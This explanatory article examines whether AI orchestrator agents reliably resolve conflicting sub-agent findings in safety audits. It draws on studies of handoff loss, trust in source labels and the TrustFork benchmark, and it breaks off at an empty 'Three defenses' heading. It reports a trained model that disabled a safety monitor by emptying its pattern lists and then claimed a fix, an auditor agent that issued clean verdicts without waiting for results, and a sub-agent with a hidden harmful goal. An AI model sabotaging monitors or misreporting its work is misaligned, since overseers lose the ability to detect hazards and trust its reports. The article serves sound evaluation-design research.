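# Can AI orchestrator agents be trusted to resolve conflicting findings in safety-critical evaluations?

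## How an orchestrated evaluation works and what counts as a conflict

An orchestrator agent is an AI agent that assigns work to other AI agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results into an overall conclusion. AI companies and researchers now run some of their evaluations this way, with each sub-agent using its own tools to investigate part of a system. Sub-agents can disagree, and the people who act on the conclusion may read only the orchestrator's summary, so how the orchestrator handles a disagreement can determine whether they learn of a hazard.

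### Agents, tools and harnesses

Every such agent is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes text in and produces text out. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. A tool is something outside the model that it can use, such as a web search, a database or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the request and feeds the result back as new text. The model and harness together make an agent, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes as an LLM "autonomously using tools in a loop".

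*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines the agent loop formally. An agent has a history $h_t$ of its actions and observations up to step $t$. The language model reads the history and picks an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$, and the harness appends the pair to the history, $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$. The model's context window limits the history's length. When the history exceeds that limit, the harness cuts material, so the agent reasons only over what remains.

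An orchestrator is an agent that calls other agents, known as sub-agents, to do parts of a job. Each sub-agent has its own tools and history, and the orchestrator normally sees only its result. According to Hugging Face, a harness drives one model through its loop, while an orchestrator manages whole agents, each with its own harness. The orchestrators discussed here are themselves language models, so an instruction such as "halt if any sub-agent reports sabotage" depends on the model following it. The same rule in the harness is ordinary code and runs the same way every time.

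Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI an input and applies grading logic to its output. A transcript is the complete record of one attempt, including tool calls and intermediate reasoning.

The main reason to split the work is that a large investigation does not fit in one context window. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research test, but used about fifteen times as many tokens (units of text) as an ordinary chat.

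### From assignment to report

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrated evaluation from start to finish. Scale AI's system is built to find out why AI agents fail, given a question and a large collection of transcripts. The orchestrator first sends out sub-agents called scouts, each of which reads a small sample and proposes hypotheses. The orchestrator ranks the hypotheses and gives each one to an investigator, which tests it against every transcript and returns a finding marked confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, with numbers attached. One finding was that 94 of 112 failed attempts that used Python had run without any error message but computed the wrong thing. The orchestrator can then send more scouts or investigators, or write the report.

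Two design choices in that system matter for conflicts. The orchestrator looks at the transcripts as little as possible, to keep its context free for coordination, so it mostly judges other agents' accounts of the evidence. The report also includes only confirmed findings. That is sensible for debugging, but in a safety audit readers would never see a hazard that was marked "inconclusive".

The assignment step can also create disagreements. Anthropic found that short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one sub-agent to study the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Reports may then differ because the sub-agents answered different questions. In the system Anthropic described, the sub-agents could not coordinate and the lead agent could not redirect them mid-search, so nobody would notice the mismatch until the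 sub-agents returned their results.

The orchestrator also has to decide when to stop searching. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang surveyed reinforcement-learning methods and, as of May 2026, had found none that explicitly trains the stopping decision.

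For example, a company about to release a model might want to know whether the model would sabotage the company's own work. An orchestrator sends five sub-agents to audit it. They are investigator agents of the kind that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe, which use tools to probe a target model for problematic behavior. One returns a transcript of sabotage, and the other four report nothing unusual.

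The transcript can be a real one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial audit at Anthropic of five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage the company. In one transcript, an engineer asks the model to fix a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory and crashing. The model edits the functions that load the monitor's patterns for deception and self-preservation so that they return empty lists, then reports that the service is fixed.

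### Four ways to arrange the agents

What happens to that one transcript depends first on which agents communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements, two of which have an orchestrator. The last column gives the coordination overhead they measured, relative to a single agent doing the same task.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the final output comes about | Orchestrator? | Overhead |
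|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | No | 58% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each sub-agent | The orchestrator combines results, over one or more rounds | Yes | 285% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other agent | The agents debate until they reach a consensus | No | 263% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each sub-agent, plus some exchange between sub-agents | The orchestrator combines results after the exchange | Yes | 515% |

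In the independent arrangement, the company gets a document with one alarming chapter and four reassuring ones, and the reader has to resolve the conflict. In the decentralized arrangement, the sub-agent with the transcript has to persuade the other four or give way. In the centralized arrangement, the orchestrator alone decides. The orchestrator also decides in the hybrid arrangement, but the other four sub-agents may have already talked the fifth out of its finding or gone back and looked again. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams contained errors better than independent ones, but that average doesn't show how an orchestrator treats a lone dissenter.

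### Kinds of conflict

Findings conflict when they cannot all be right, or when they support different verdicts. The simplest case is a factual contradiction. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sub-agents reading separate documents that report different revenue figures for the same company and year. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts factual conflicts by cause: a change over time, a difference in scope or definition, a difference in measurement, or a direct disagreement between sources. In the first three cases, both claims may be right about slightly different things. Models handled some types better than others in that study, with complete recall across 32 models averaging 38.9% for measurement conflicts and 18.0% for direct disagreements.

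Sub-agents can also agree on the evidence and differ on the verdict. Treutlein and colleagues had one model grade the same kinds of responses under two standards. The loose standard counted any flaw, however subtle, that could indicate sabotage, while the strict one required clear signs that no honest mistake would explain. The grader found some sabotage even in the harmless models under the loose standard, but none under the strict one. Human reviewers have split in a similar way. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. METR, an outside evaluator that had read the unredacted case, marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain" in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). More facts may not settle a dispute like this one unless the two sides also agree on how much evidence they require.

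Sub-agents can also disagree about severity. METR grades its own objections as minor, significant or critical according to how far they threaten the key conclusion. It lowered one from significant to minor after Anthropic privately shared more information about its training environments, so a rating depends partly on what the rater knows. If one sub-agent calls the sabotage transcript critical and another calls it minor, the orchestrator needs to find out what each had seen. Averaging the two ratings would give "significant", which may not fit the evidence either had seen.

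### Why "found nothing" is weaker evidence

The five-agent case is a distinct kind of conflict, in which one agent finds a hazard and the other four find nothing. All five reports can be accurate, because a genuine transcript shows that the model behaved hazardously at least once, while the four clean reports show only that the other agents did not find the hazard where they looked. The reports conflict only in the verdict each seems to support.

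How much a clean report should count depends on the chance $d$ that an agent finds sabotage if the model is a saboteur, and the chance $f$ that it reports sabotage if the model is harmless. A report of sabotage multiplies the odds that the model is a saboteur by $d/f$. A clean report multiplies them by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, which is close to 1 when $d$ is small.

For a hard target, $d$ can be very small. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a model that researchers had trained to keep a goal secret. A single agent uncovered the goal in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised that to 42%. The table below uses these figures only as plausible values, because they come from one target and from agents that are now old. It also assumes a 10% prior chance that the model is a saboteur, a 1% false-alarm rate, and independent errors across sub-agents.

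| Chance that one agent finds real sabotage ($d$) | Probability of sabotage if all five report nothing | Probability if one reports sabotage and four report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.5% | 46% |
| 42% | 0.8% | 35% |
| 90% | below 0.001% | 0.1% |

With weak searchers, the lone report raises the probability from 10% to nearly one half, despite four clean reports. With very good searchers, the same five reports suggest a false alarm. The count is four to one in every row, so the orchestrator cannot use it to determine which row applies.

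The false-alarm rate also matters, and the orchestrator can lower it by having someone check the transcript. If the check leaves only a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a harmless model would yield such a report, the bottom-right figure in the table rises from 0.1% to about 9%. It should not rise to certainty, because one of the harmless models in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor could not substantiate any further clear sabotage by it. The table also assumes that the sub-agents' reports are independent. If the four quiet sub-agents share a blind spot, their reports count for less than the table implies, and the figure should be higher.

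In practice, $d$ is hard to estimate because a clean report often shows little about how thorough the search was. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in company agent systems, describes an auditor agent that issued inspection commands, waited less than a second, and gave clean verdicts before the output had arrived, so those verdicts provided almost no evidence of safety. A diligent search can also fall short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models for sabotage in 297 scenarios and still urged caution, partly because the scenarios covered a limited range of misbehavior. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was on this point. A model that recognizes a test may behave well during it, which lowers the chance of detection however many tests the auditors run.

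### What makes an evaluation safety-critical

An evaluation is safety-critical when a miss (a real hazard that the final report does not flag) does far more harm than a false alarm, and when the report informs a decision that is hard to reverse. If a miss does harm $C_m$ and a false alarm does harm $C_f$, holding the release is better whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds $C_f/(C_f + C_m)$. If a miss is fifty times as harmful, the threshold is about 2%. With searchers as weak as those in the top row of the table, even five clean reports out of five leave the risk at 5.5%, which is too high for release.

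Catching an error later limits the harm only if someone can still undo it. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it may already have used the model to write research code or design experiments. Treutlein and colleagues point out that sabotage in that work could make the next generation of models less safe. Evaluators working before release also lack evidence from public use. METR judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, but said it would have been less confident had the model not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

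### Four questions about trust

"Can the orchestrator be trusted?" runs together several abilities that can fail separately. It helps to ask four questions.

- Does the conflict reach the orchestrator? The sub-agent that saw the sabotage has to put it in its message. In the revenue example from Zhang and colleagues, a sub-agent reads the second figure but leaves it out of its summary, and the lead agent has nothing to compare.
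- Does the orchestrator notice? All five reports may arrive intact, and it may still file the disabled monitor under "minor coding errors" without connecting it to the four statements that nothing was wrong.
- Does it decide correctly? It might side with the majority, or with the most fluent report, when it should have opened the transcript.
- Does it say when it cannot decide? The honest output may be that the evidence does not settle the matter and that a person should look before release.

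A model that detects a conflict will not necessarily handle it well. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) cites an evaluation in which models detected many conflicts but often favored one piece of evidence without justification. In the paper's own experiments, AI judges were explicitly allowed to leave a conflict unresolved but did so too rarely.

The chances of success at each step also multiply, so an orchestrated team that gets each of the first three steps right 90% of the time reaches a correct decision in about 73% of conflicts. Escalating to a person can correct some of the remaining cases, but only those where the orchestrator received and noticed the conflict. Many studies give a single model two contradictory passages, so they don't test whether an orchestrator would have received both. As Zhang and colleagues note, separate agents must retrieve and report both claims before any model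 can compare them.

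## How conflicts disappear before the orchestrator can compare them

### Two accurate summaries

A contradiction can be lost in an investigation even when every report is true. Suppose an orchestrator splits the record of the disabled safety monitor between two sub-agents. One reads the model's messages to the engineer and reports that the model dealt with a memory problem and announced a fix. The other reads the code and reports that the model edited the functions that load the monitor's patterns and that the service no longer crashes. The second sub-agent also sees that the functions now return empty lists, but it leaves this out because programmers often use empty lists as placeholders and it never saw the claim that the monitor was working again. The orchestrator therefore can't see that the code contradicts that claim.

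Each sub-agent reads its share of the sources and summarizes what it judges important. It can't reliably tell which details contradict other findings, because the conflicting detail may be in another sub-agent's sources, and that sub-agent, working in parallel, may not have found it yet. More careful summarizing helps only if the sub-agent happens to keep the right detail.

Good instructions could make up for some of this by telling each sub-agent what to look for, but orchestrators often leave out background that sub-agents need. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write the prompts for teams of agents. The models omitted a needed piece of shared context from reviewer-style roles 17.3% to 44.9% of the time, depending on how the team was arranged. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator built software through a coding sub-agent that received only what the orchestrator wrote in each call.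 In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required detail but never passed it on. Compliance-review builds with such an omission averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest. A sub-agent that hasn't been told what the monitor is for is even less likely to mention the empty lists.

### Following 73 planted contradictions

Zhang and colleagues measured where these losses happen. They used 11 due-diligence tasks, in which agents review a company's documents and write a report of red flags. In each task, they changed some copies of numbers that recurred across the documents, creating five to seven contradictions per task and 73 in all. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint of the contradictions. A report passed for a given contradiction if another language model judged that it explicitly flagged the discrepancy and described both quantities correctly.

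Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each of three policies, with the same spending limit, giving 438 observations per policy. Under the first policy, a single agent did everything. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could read documents itself, create sub-agents and give them overlapping assignments. Under mandatory delegation, each sub-agent read its own portion of the documents, and the orchestrator could not open any documents.

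To track the evidence, the researchers defined a quantity called Pair Recall. Conflict $i$ consists of two claims, $A_i$ and $B_i$, and $E_i^t$ is the set of those claims present at stage $t$ of the pipeline. Over $N$ conflicts,

$$\text{Pair Recall at stage } t = \frac{\text{number of conflicts } i \text{ with both } A_i \text{ and } B_i \text{ in } E_i^t}{N}.$$

One claim without the other earns no credit. The first three rows below are Pair Recall at successive stages, pooled over the three models.

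| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Mandatory delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both claims reached the agent writing the report | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both claims | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams under mandatory delegation found the most evidence and flagged the fewest conflicts. Their sub-agents collectively read both conflicting claims in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 (35.2%).

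The mandatory teams flagged more conflicts than a single agent only when one sub-agent had read both claims. In those 111 cases, the teams flagged 34.2% of the conflicts and the single agent flagged 22.5%. In the 190 cases where the two claims went to different sub-agents, the teams flagged 10.0% and the single agent flagged 18.9%. Because these cases were more common, the teams flagged fewer conflicts overall.

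Even when both claims reached the orchestrator, it usually missed the conflict if they came from different contributors, flagging only 6 of 35 such cases. When one contributor supplied both claims, it flagged 52 of 72. These two groups account for all 58 conflicts that the mandatory teams caught, so in about nine in ten of their catches, one contributor had already put the two figures together.

Splitting the documents explains only part of the loss. Sub-agents that had read both claims still left out at least one of them 50.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% when the claims were split.

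Every model had its highest detection rate when delegation was optional, but for different reasons. Haiku created sub-agents in all 22 runs, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% when working alone to 30.1%. Its orchestrator's own reading added almost nothing, since the sub-agents reported both claims in 37.0% of cases and the orchestrator had both in 37.7%. The more likely cause is that assignments overlapped, so one sub-agent more often read both claims (24.0%, against 17.1% under mandatory delegation). The two GPT models delegated in fewer than half of their runs, and for each model the sub-agents reported both claims in only 1 of 146 cases. Both models were close to working alone, yet their detection rates also rose, by 7.5 and 2.1 percentage points. With two runs per model, some of that increase may be noise.

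The mandatory policy forces delegation, divides the documents and bars the orchestrator from the sources all at once, so the study can't separate their effects. The split conflicts may also have been harder, since the single agent did somewhat worse on them too. All the conflicts were numerical, and all three models come from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines. A frontier model would probably flag more than 6 of 35 when both claims reach it, but it still could not flag a figure that a sub-agent never sent. A stronger sub-agent would still be judging relevance without knowing what the others had found.

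Zhang and colleagues advise designers to let assignments overlap and to let the orchestrator inspect sources. They leave two studies for later work. One would give every team identical evidence and vary only which agent receives it. The other would test report formats that keep both claims. An evaluator could also plant conflicts like these to test its orchestrator before relying on it.

Letting the sub-agents talk to each other may not be enough to prevent this. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents 65 decisions in which the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong option. In one, the group must choose a place to evacuate to, but only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A single agent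 with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to pool them did so 30.1% of the time after discussion. The agents could use a fact once somebody stated it, but they rarely tried to find out what the others knew. Nobody had told them that their information differed, and the models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now well behind the frontier. A simple structured protocol for sharing information improved the results substantially, so the failure comes at least partly from how the agents behave by default.

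### Warnings that arrive weakened

A sub-agent can also report a hazard without making clear that it must block the next step. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows in which a reviewer correctly spots that an action is forbidden until someone resolves a problem. In the paper's example, a document must not be sent because it lacks a required security approval. The handoff mentions the approval but only as a formality, and the next agent sends the document.

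They ran 1,296 such episodes on six model configurations, all with a correct reviewer, and varied how the handoff was written. When the handoff carried the reviewer's judgment unchanged, every restriction survived and no agent took a forbidden action. Compressing the judgment through several stages weakened or lost it in 97.2% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened or lost the judgment less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%).

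In the study, restoring the full description of the restriction to one set of damaged handoffs cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related comparison, restoring only the label that marked the problem as a reason to stop cut them from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the statement of what was missing left them at 73.4%. This suggests that when a sub-agent in an audit reports "the model emptied the monitor's pattern lists," it should also write that the finding blocks release until someone explains it.

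These percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The tasks were synthetic, the researchers chose types of handoff likely to weaken a warning, and the receiving agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. An orchestrator with different instructions might question the caveat.

Losses also build up when agents summarize summaries, which can happen when an orchestrator runs so long that its harness repeatedly condenses its history. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of learning the hidden rules of 56 small game worlds. Either a single agent played eight lives and kept the full record, or eight agents played one life each and left a 300-character note for the next. That length was enough, since even the weakest model tested won 95.8% of its games when given a designer's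 note of the same length. Yet 19% to 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the chain.

The limit on length mattered less than the writer's lack of access to the full record. When the writer of each note could consult that record, rather than just the previous note and one life, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. Telling the writer to include evidence, or to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. Stronger models had the same trouble in harder worlds. A rule that takes several lives to notice resembles a contradiction between two documents, because the early writer can't know which observation will matter. A final report should therefore draw on the original transcripts instead of the last summary. In one real safety audit, a summary lost incriminating transcripts.

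### When both claims are in view

Agents miss most conflicts even without a handoff. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, single agents read both claims in 220 cases and flagged 71 conflicts, about a third as many.

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this ability in nine models across 238 tasks. Each model worked alone, using tools to serve a simulated user, and passed if it detected the conflict without exposing or altering protected data. The scores below include a human check of each result.

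| Conflict | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states something false, such as that sushi comes from Korea | 71 | 7.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 67.6% (MiniMax-M3) |
| The user's email matches a customer record but the name does not | 93 | 11.8% (gpt-oss-120b) | 73.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| One record shows that another is out of date | 74 | 23.0% (gpt-oss-120b) | 79.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

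No model did well on all three types of conflict. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at one type and the worst at another, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

The mismatched names are the most informative case for an orchestrator, because catching them only requires comparing two fields. Models detected the mismatch no more often when the user made one simple request than when the user made three complicated ones, and no more often when the names were completely different than when they looked alike. If overload or subtlety were the cause, the models should have done better on the easy versions. It seems more likely that they often didn't compare the names at all.

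Some models noticed a conflict and later ignored it. In one task, the database marked a phone number as not in use. When the user kept insisting on that number, some models changed course, including GPT-5.1, which then used it.

KC-Bench ran each task only once, used mostly small or outdated models, and didn't test teams. Its false-premise tasks measure willingness to contradict a user rather than the ability to reconcile two reports.

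The largest body of evidence on teams comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which covers 7,300 debates on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. In most settings, the agents answered independently, then saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise over up to five rounds, so they could see where they disagreed. The researchers classified what went wrong in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

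The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these failed debates and reached a faulty consensus in 83.4%. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative than the first figure, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer after several rounds has almost by definition failed to correct something. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents agreed prematurely in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong framing after a correction in 60% and 8%, respectively. The labeling method differed between the groups, and only the labeler of the successful debates was blind to the outcome, so the true gaps may be smaller.

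Correct agents usually failed to persuade the group when they were outnumbered. Groups suppressed a correct minority in 13.5% of debates, and a correct minority persuaded the group in 5.8%. On ethics questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%.

In some of Pitre and colleagues' runs, a supervising agent reviewed the answers, asked follow-up questions and made the final decision, which is close to what an orchestrator does. These groups flipped between answers less but were wrong about as often as groups without a supervisor. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference either. Giving the agents access to source documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. The study used open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to frontier systems.

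### Short summaries or full traces

Developers disagree about how much a sub-agent should send back. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main reason is "context rot", meaning that a model recalls any particular piece of its context less accurately as the context grows. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead told developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages" (a trace is a transcript). Otherwise, Yan argued, agents act on assumptions the others can't see, and their work doesn't fit together.

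Each side concedes part of the other's case. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarizing can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later, and advises developers to capture everything relevant first and trim afterward. Yan accepts that full traces eventually overflow the context window, and proposes using a separate model to compress them.

Sending everything an agent produces doesn't reliably improve results. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that, in a pipeline of specialized agents, passing on the full output with all its reasoning used the most tokens and did clearly worse than the best alternatives. Very concise messages also did poorly in that pipeline, while passing on each agent's finished output without the reasoning worked relatively well.

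*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a way to state the trade-off. Let $G_M$ be the negative logarithm of the chance of success when an agent starts from a summary, and $G_H$ the same quantity when it starts from the full record. If the length of the context made no difference to performance, the cost of the handoff would be

$$h = G_M - G_H.$$

For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time from the full record and 80% from the summary, then $h = \ln(0.90/0.80) \approx 0.12$. In practice, a shorter context also makes each step more reliable, and splitting the work helps when that gain exceeds $h$. But $h$ depends on the task. A summary may lose almost nothing when the gist is enough, and nearly everything when the answer depends on one figure. So a large average gain on research questions, like the 90.2% that Anthropic reported, doesn't show that the same team would catch a contradiction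 in a safety evaluation.

Cognition later took a more moderate position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported success with teams in which one agent writes the code and the others advise. Cognition's review agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's history, and it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. So a checking agent may do better when it sees less of another agent's reasoning, provided it can see the work itself. Yan also found that managing agents wrongly treat their sub-agents as having the same information they have, and that sub-agents don't by default send back discoveries for the others to use. These are a company's observations about its own product, but they match the failures in the controlled studies.

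As a compromise, Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save their full work to files and send the orchestrator a short message that references them. This keeps the evidence available for checking. But the orchestrator will open a file only if it has a reason to, and it has none if the message omits the second revenue figure.

To catch that kind of conflict, sub-agents probably need to report checkable details even when they look unremarkable, including figures, dates, who approved what, and the source of each. If the format were fixed, ordinary code in the harness could then compare two values for the same quantity without relying on a model to notice a mismatch. None of these studies tested this. Liu's result with ledgers gives some reason to doubt it would work, although those ledgers recorded conclusions that the writer had to work out, whereas a sub-agent would only have to copy a figure.

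## How an orchestrator decides which sub-agent to believe

When conflicting findings do reach the orchestrator, it has to decide which to believe, usually without having seen what either sub-agent saw. Suppose one sub-agent reports that the model disabled the safety monitor, and another that reviewed the same change reports a routine memory fix. The orchestrator could read the code itself or compare both reports with the other sub-agents' findings. It could also check how often each source has been right before, or favor the one with the more impressive name.

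### What could count in a source's favor

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists what people consider when they weigh new information: whether it fits what they already know, how reliable the source has been, and whether the source has an interest in persuading them. An orchestrator could use the same cues.

A track record helps the orchestrator estimate a sub-agent's detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, which determine how far its report should shift the odds. Suppose two sub-agents each catch 80% of real cases of sabotage, but one raises false alarms on 1% of harmless models and the other on 40%. If the prior probability of sabotage is 10%, a report of sabotage from the first raises it to 90%, while the same report from the second raises it to only 18%. *Position* (2026) proposes that orchestrators work this way, holding an explicit probability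 for each possible answer and updating it with every message according to the sender's reliability.

An orchestrator often creates its sub-agents for a single job, so they have no track records of their own. The models they run on may have one, if somebody has tested them on similar cases with known answers. Otherwise, the orchestrator has to check some claims itself to learn which sub-agents to trust.

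Models don't always make such checks even when they could. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that models followed malicious advice even when they were able to judge the available moves well. The paper proposes a harness that asks the model three questions in separate contexts: what the adviser recommends, how good the result would be, and what the model would do without advice. This keeps the adviser's arguments away from the model that acts. The harness also maintains a running estimate of the adviser's intentions.

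An orchestrator can check a sub-agent's displayed identity without any work, and models do respond to such labels. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of items with the same meaning but different source labels and asked which was better. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing a paper labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about medicine and 19% when it was about computer vision. Others were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name and 53% when it was identified by its social media handle, and some models favored sources with fewer followers. Telling the models to ignore the source was largely ineffective. The models were small or are now old, but the larger ones had stronger preferences, so greater capability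 may not solve this.

Seeing a peer's name can also lead an agent to abandon its own reasoning. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives examples of agents that reached a correct conclusion and then deferred to a peer. When the researchers removed the identity cues, the agents engaged more with the arguments.

### When another sub-agent contradicts risky advice

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how orchestrators choose between sub-agents in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks, such as freeing disk space or summarizing a web page. Each task has a hidden danger, such as a file with harmful instructions. The orchestrator can't inspect or change the files itself, so it has to work through four sub-agents, three of which serve the user. The fourth gives risky advice because it has a private goal, which is to ignore the danger, follow the harmful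 instructions, or gain control of the work.

The orchestrator decides whose advice to adopt and who carries out the work. Depending on the task, it may consult any number of sub-agents, or it must consult exactly two or all four. Eight models served as orchestrators under three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. Another language model judged the runs, and on a sample of 96 it matched expert labels 92.7% of the time on the measure most relevant here.

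That measure is how often the orchestrator adopts or carries out the risky advice when evidence from another sub-agent contradicts it. The average was 72.0%, and systems ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. In one run, GPT-5.6-Luna had two sub-agents document an add-on that contained harmful instructions. The first wrote the documentation but left the instructions active, and the second warned that they were still active. The orchestrator sent this warning to the first sub-agent to resolve, then accepted that sub-agent's report that the job was complete. An audit orchestrator could make the same mistake by asking the sub-agent that reported a routine memory fix to decide whether the fix had disabled the monitor.

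When the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Part of the reason is that a sub-agent may suggest a harmless way to do the job without mentioning that another sub-agent's way is dangerous. Even when the orchestrator consulted all four, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

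More responses also brought more support for the bad advice. When the orchestrator heard from all four sub-agents instead of choosing how many to consult, the share of tasks with evidence against the risky response rose from 16.2% to 35.2%, but the share with evidence in its favor rose from 39.0% to 64.5%. Adoption of unsafe advice fell from 63.8% to 33.5%, while the share of tasks in which the risk carried through to the outcome fell by only five percentage points from 28.6%.

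When the orchestrator corrected itself before anyone acted, the risk still carried through in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterward. This is one reason not to apply the TrustFork figures directly to audits, where an orchestrator that first believes the wrong report can usually return to the transcripts before it writes its conclusion.

### What changing the labels did

TrustFork can change the identity that a sub-agent displays without changing the model that runs it. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels truthfully showed which sub-agents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when those labels were reversed. Swapping two sub-agents' model names raised adoption of the risky advice from 56.2% to 70.8%. After contradicting evidence had arrived, the swap still raised adoption from 58.0% to 69.9%.

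Some of these differences, including part of the near tripling from reversed family labels, may come from the models behind the four sub-agents rather than from the labels. The researchers built 63 tasks for each of 30 scenarios, exactly enough to use each combination of seven identity displays, three risky goals and three consultation rules once. The mix of models also varied, and in the paper's examples it changes along with the label. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because Khan and colleagues found label preferences when the content was the same.

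Orchestrators also favored sub-agents from their own family. In mixed groups, the sub-agent that actually came from the orchestrator's family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than it would have under an even split. When a correction came from one sub-agent of the same family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from one of another family. But the orchestrator had consulted the risky sub-agent first in 61.2% of the same-family cases, compared with 23.6% of the others, so it may have been keeping to an early preference.

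### Why a system with little harm can score worst

Among the eight systems that used OpenCode, those run by Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest scores for final harm, at 12.6 and 13.6 out of 100. They also had the highest rates of acting on contradicted advice, at 92.0% and 100.0%.

Final harm and the conditional rate have different denominators. Final harm is an average over all runs, including those in which the orchestrator never obtained the risky response or refused the dangerous step at once. The conditional rate covers only the runs in which a risky response arrived and another sub-agent's evidence contradicted it. Suppose two systems each run 1,000 tasks. The first encounters such a conflict in only 20 tasks and sides with the risky response in 19, so its conditional rate is 95%. The second encounters one in 300 tasks and sides with the risky response in 150, so its rate is only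 50%, but it makes nearly eight times as many errors. The first system's 20 cases may also be unusually hard, since it has already avoided the easy ones.

This is a likely explanation for the Kimi results, but Mao and colleagues don't report how many cases each system's rate is based on, and a rate of exactly 100.0% could come from very few. They interpret the result as evidence that a system can have a low harm score despite a poor decision process, and the Kimi systems did score at least twice as badly as GPT-5.6-Sol on checking before acting. Both explanations could be true. The pattern doesn't hold for every system, since Minimax-M2.5 under OpenClaw had the most final harm (42.0) and a conditional rate of 90.9%.

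For a safety evaluation, the conditional rate matters more than the overall rate. An orchestrator that rarely meets conflicts will have a good overall record however it resolves them, so that record is weak evidence of how it would handle an audit in which one sub-agent finds sabotage.

### Three defenses

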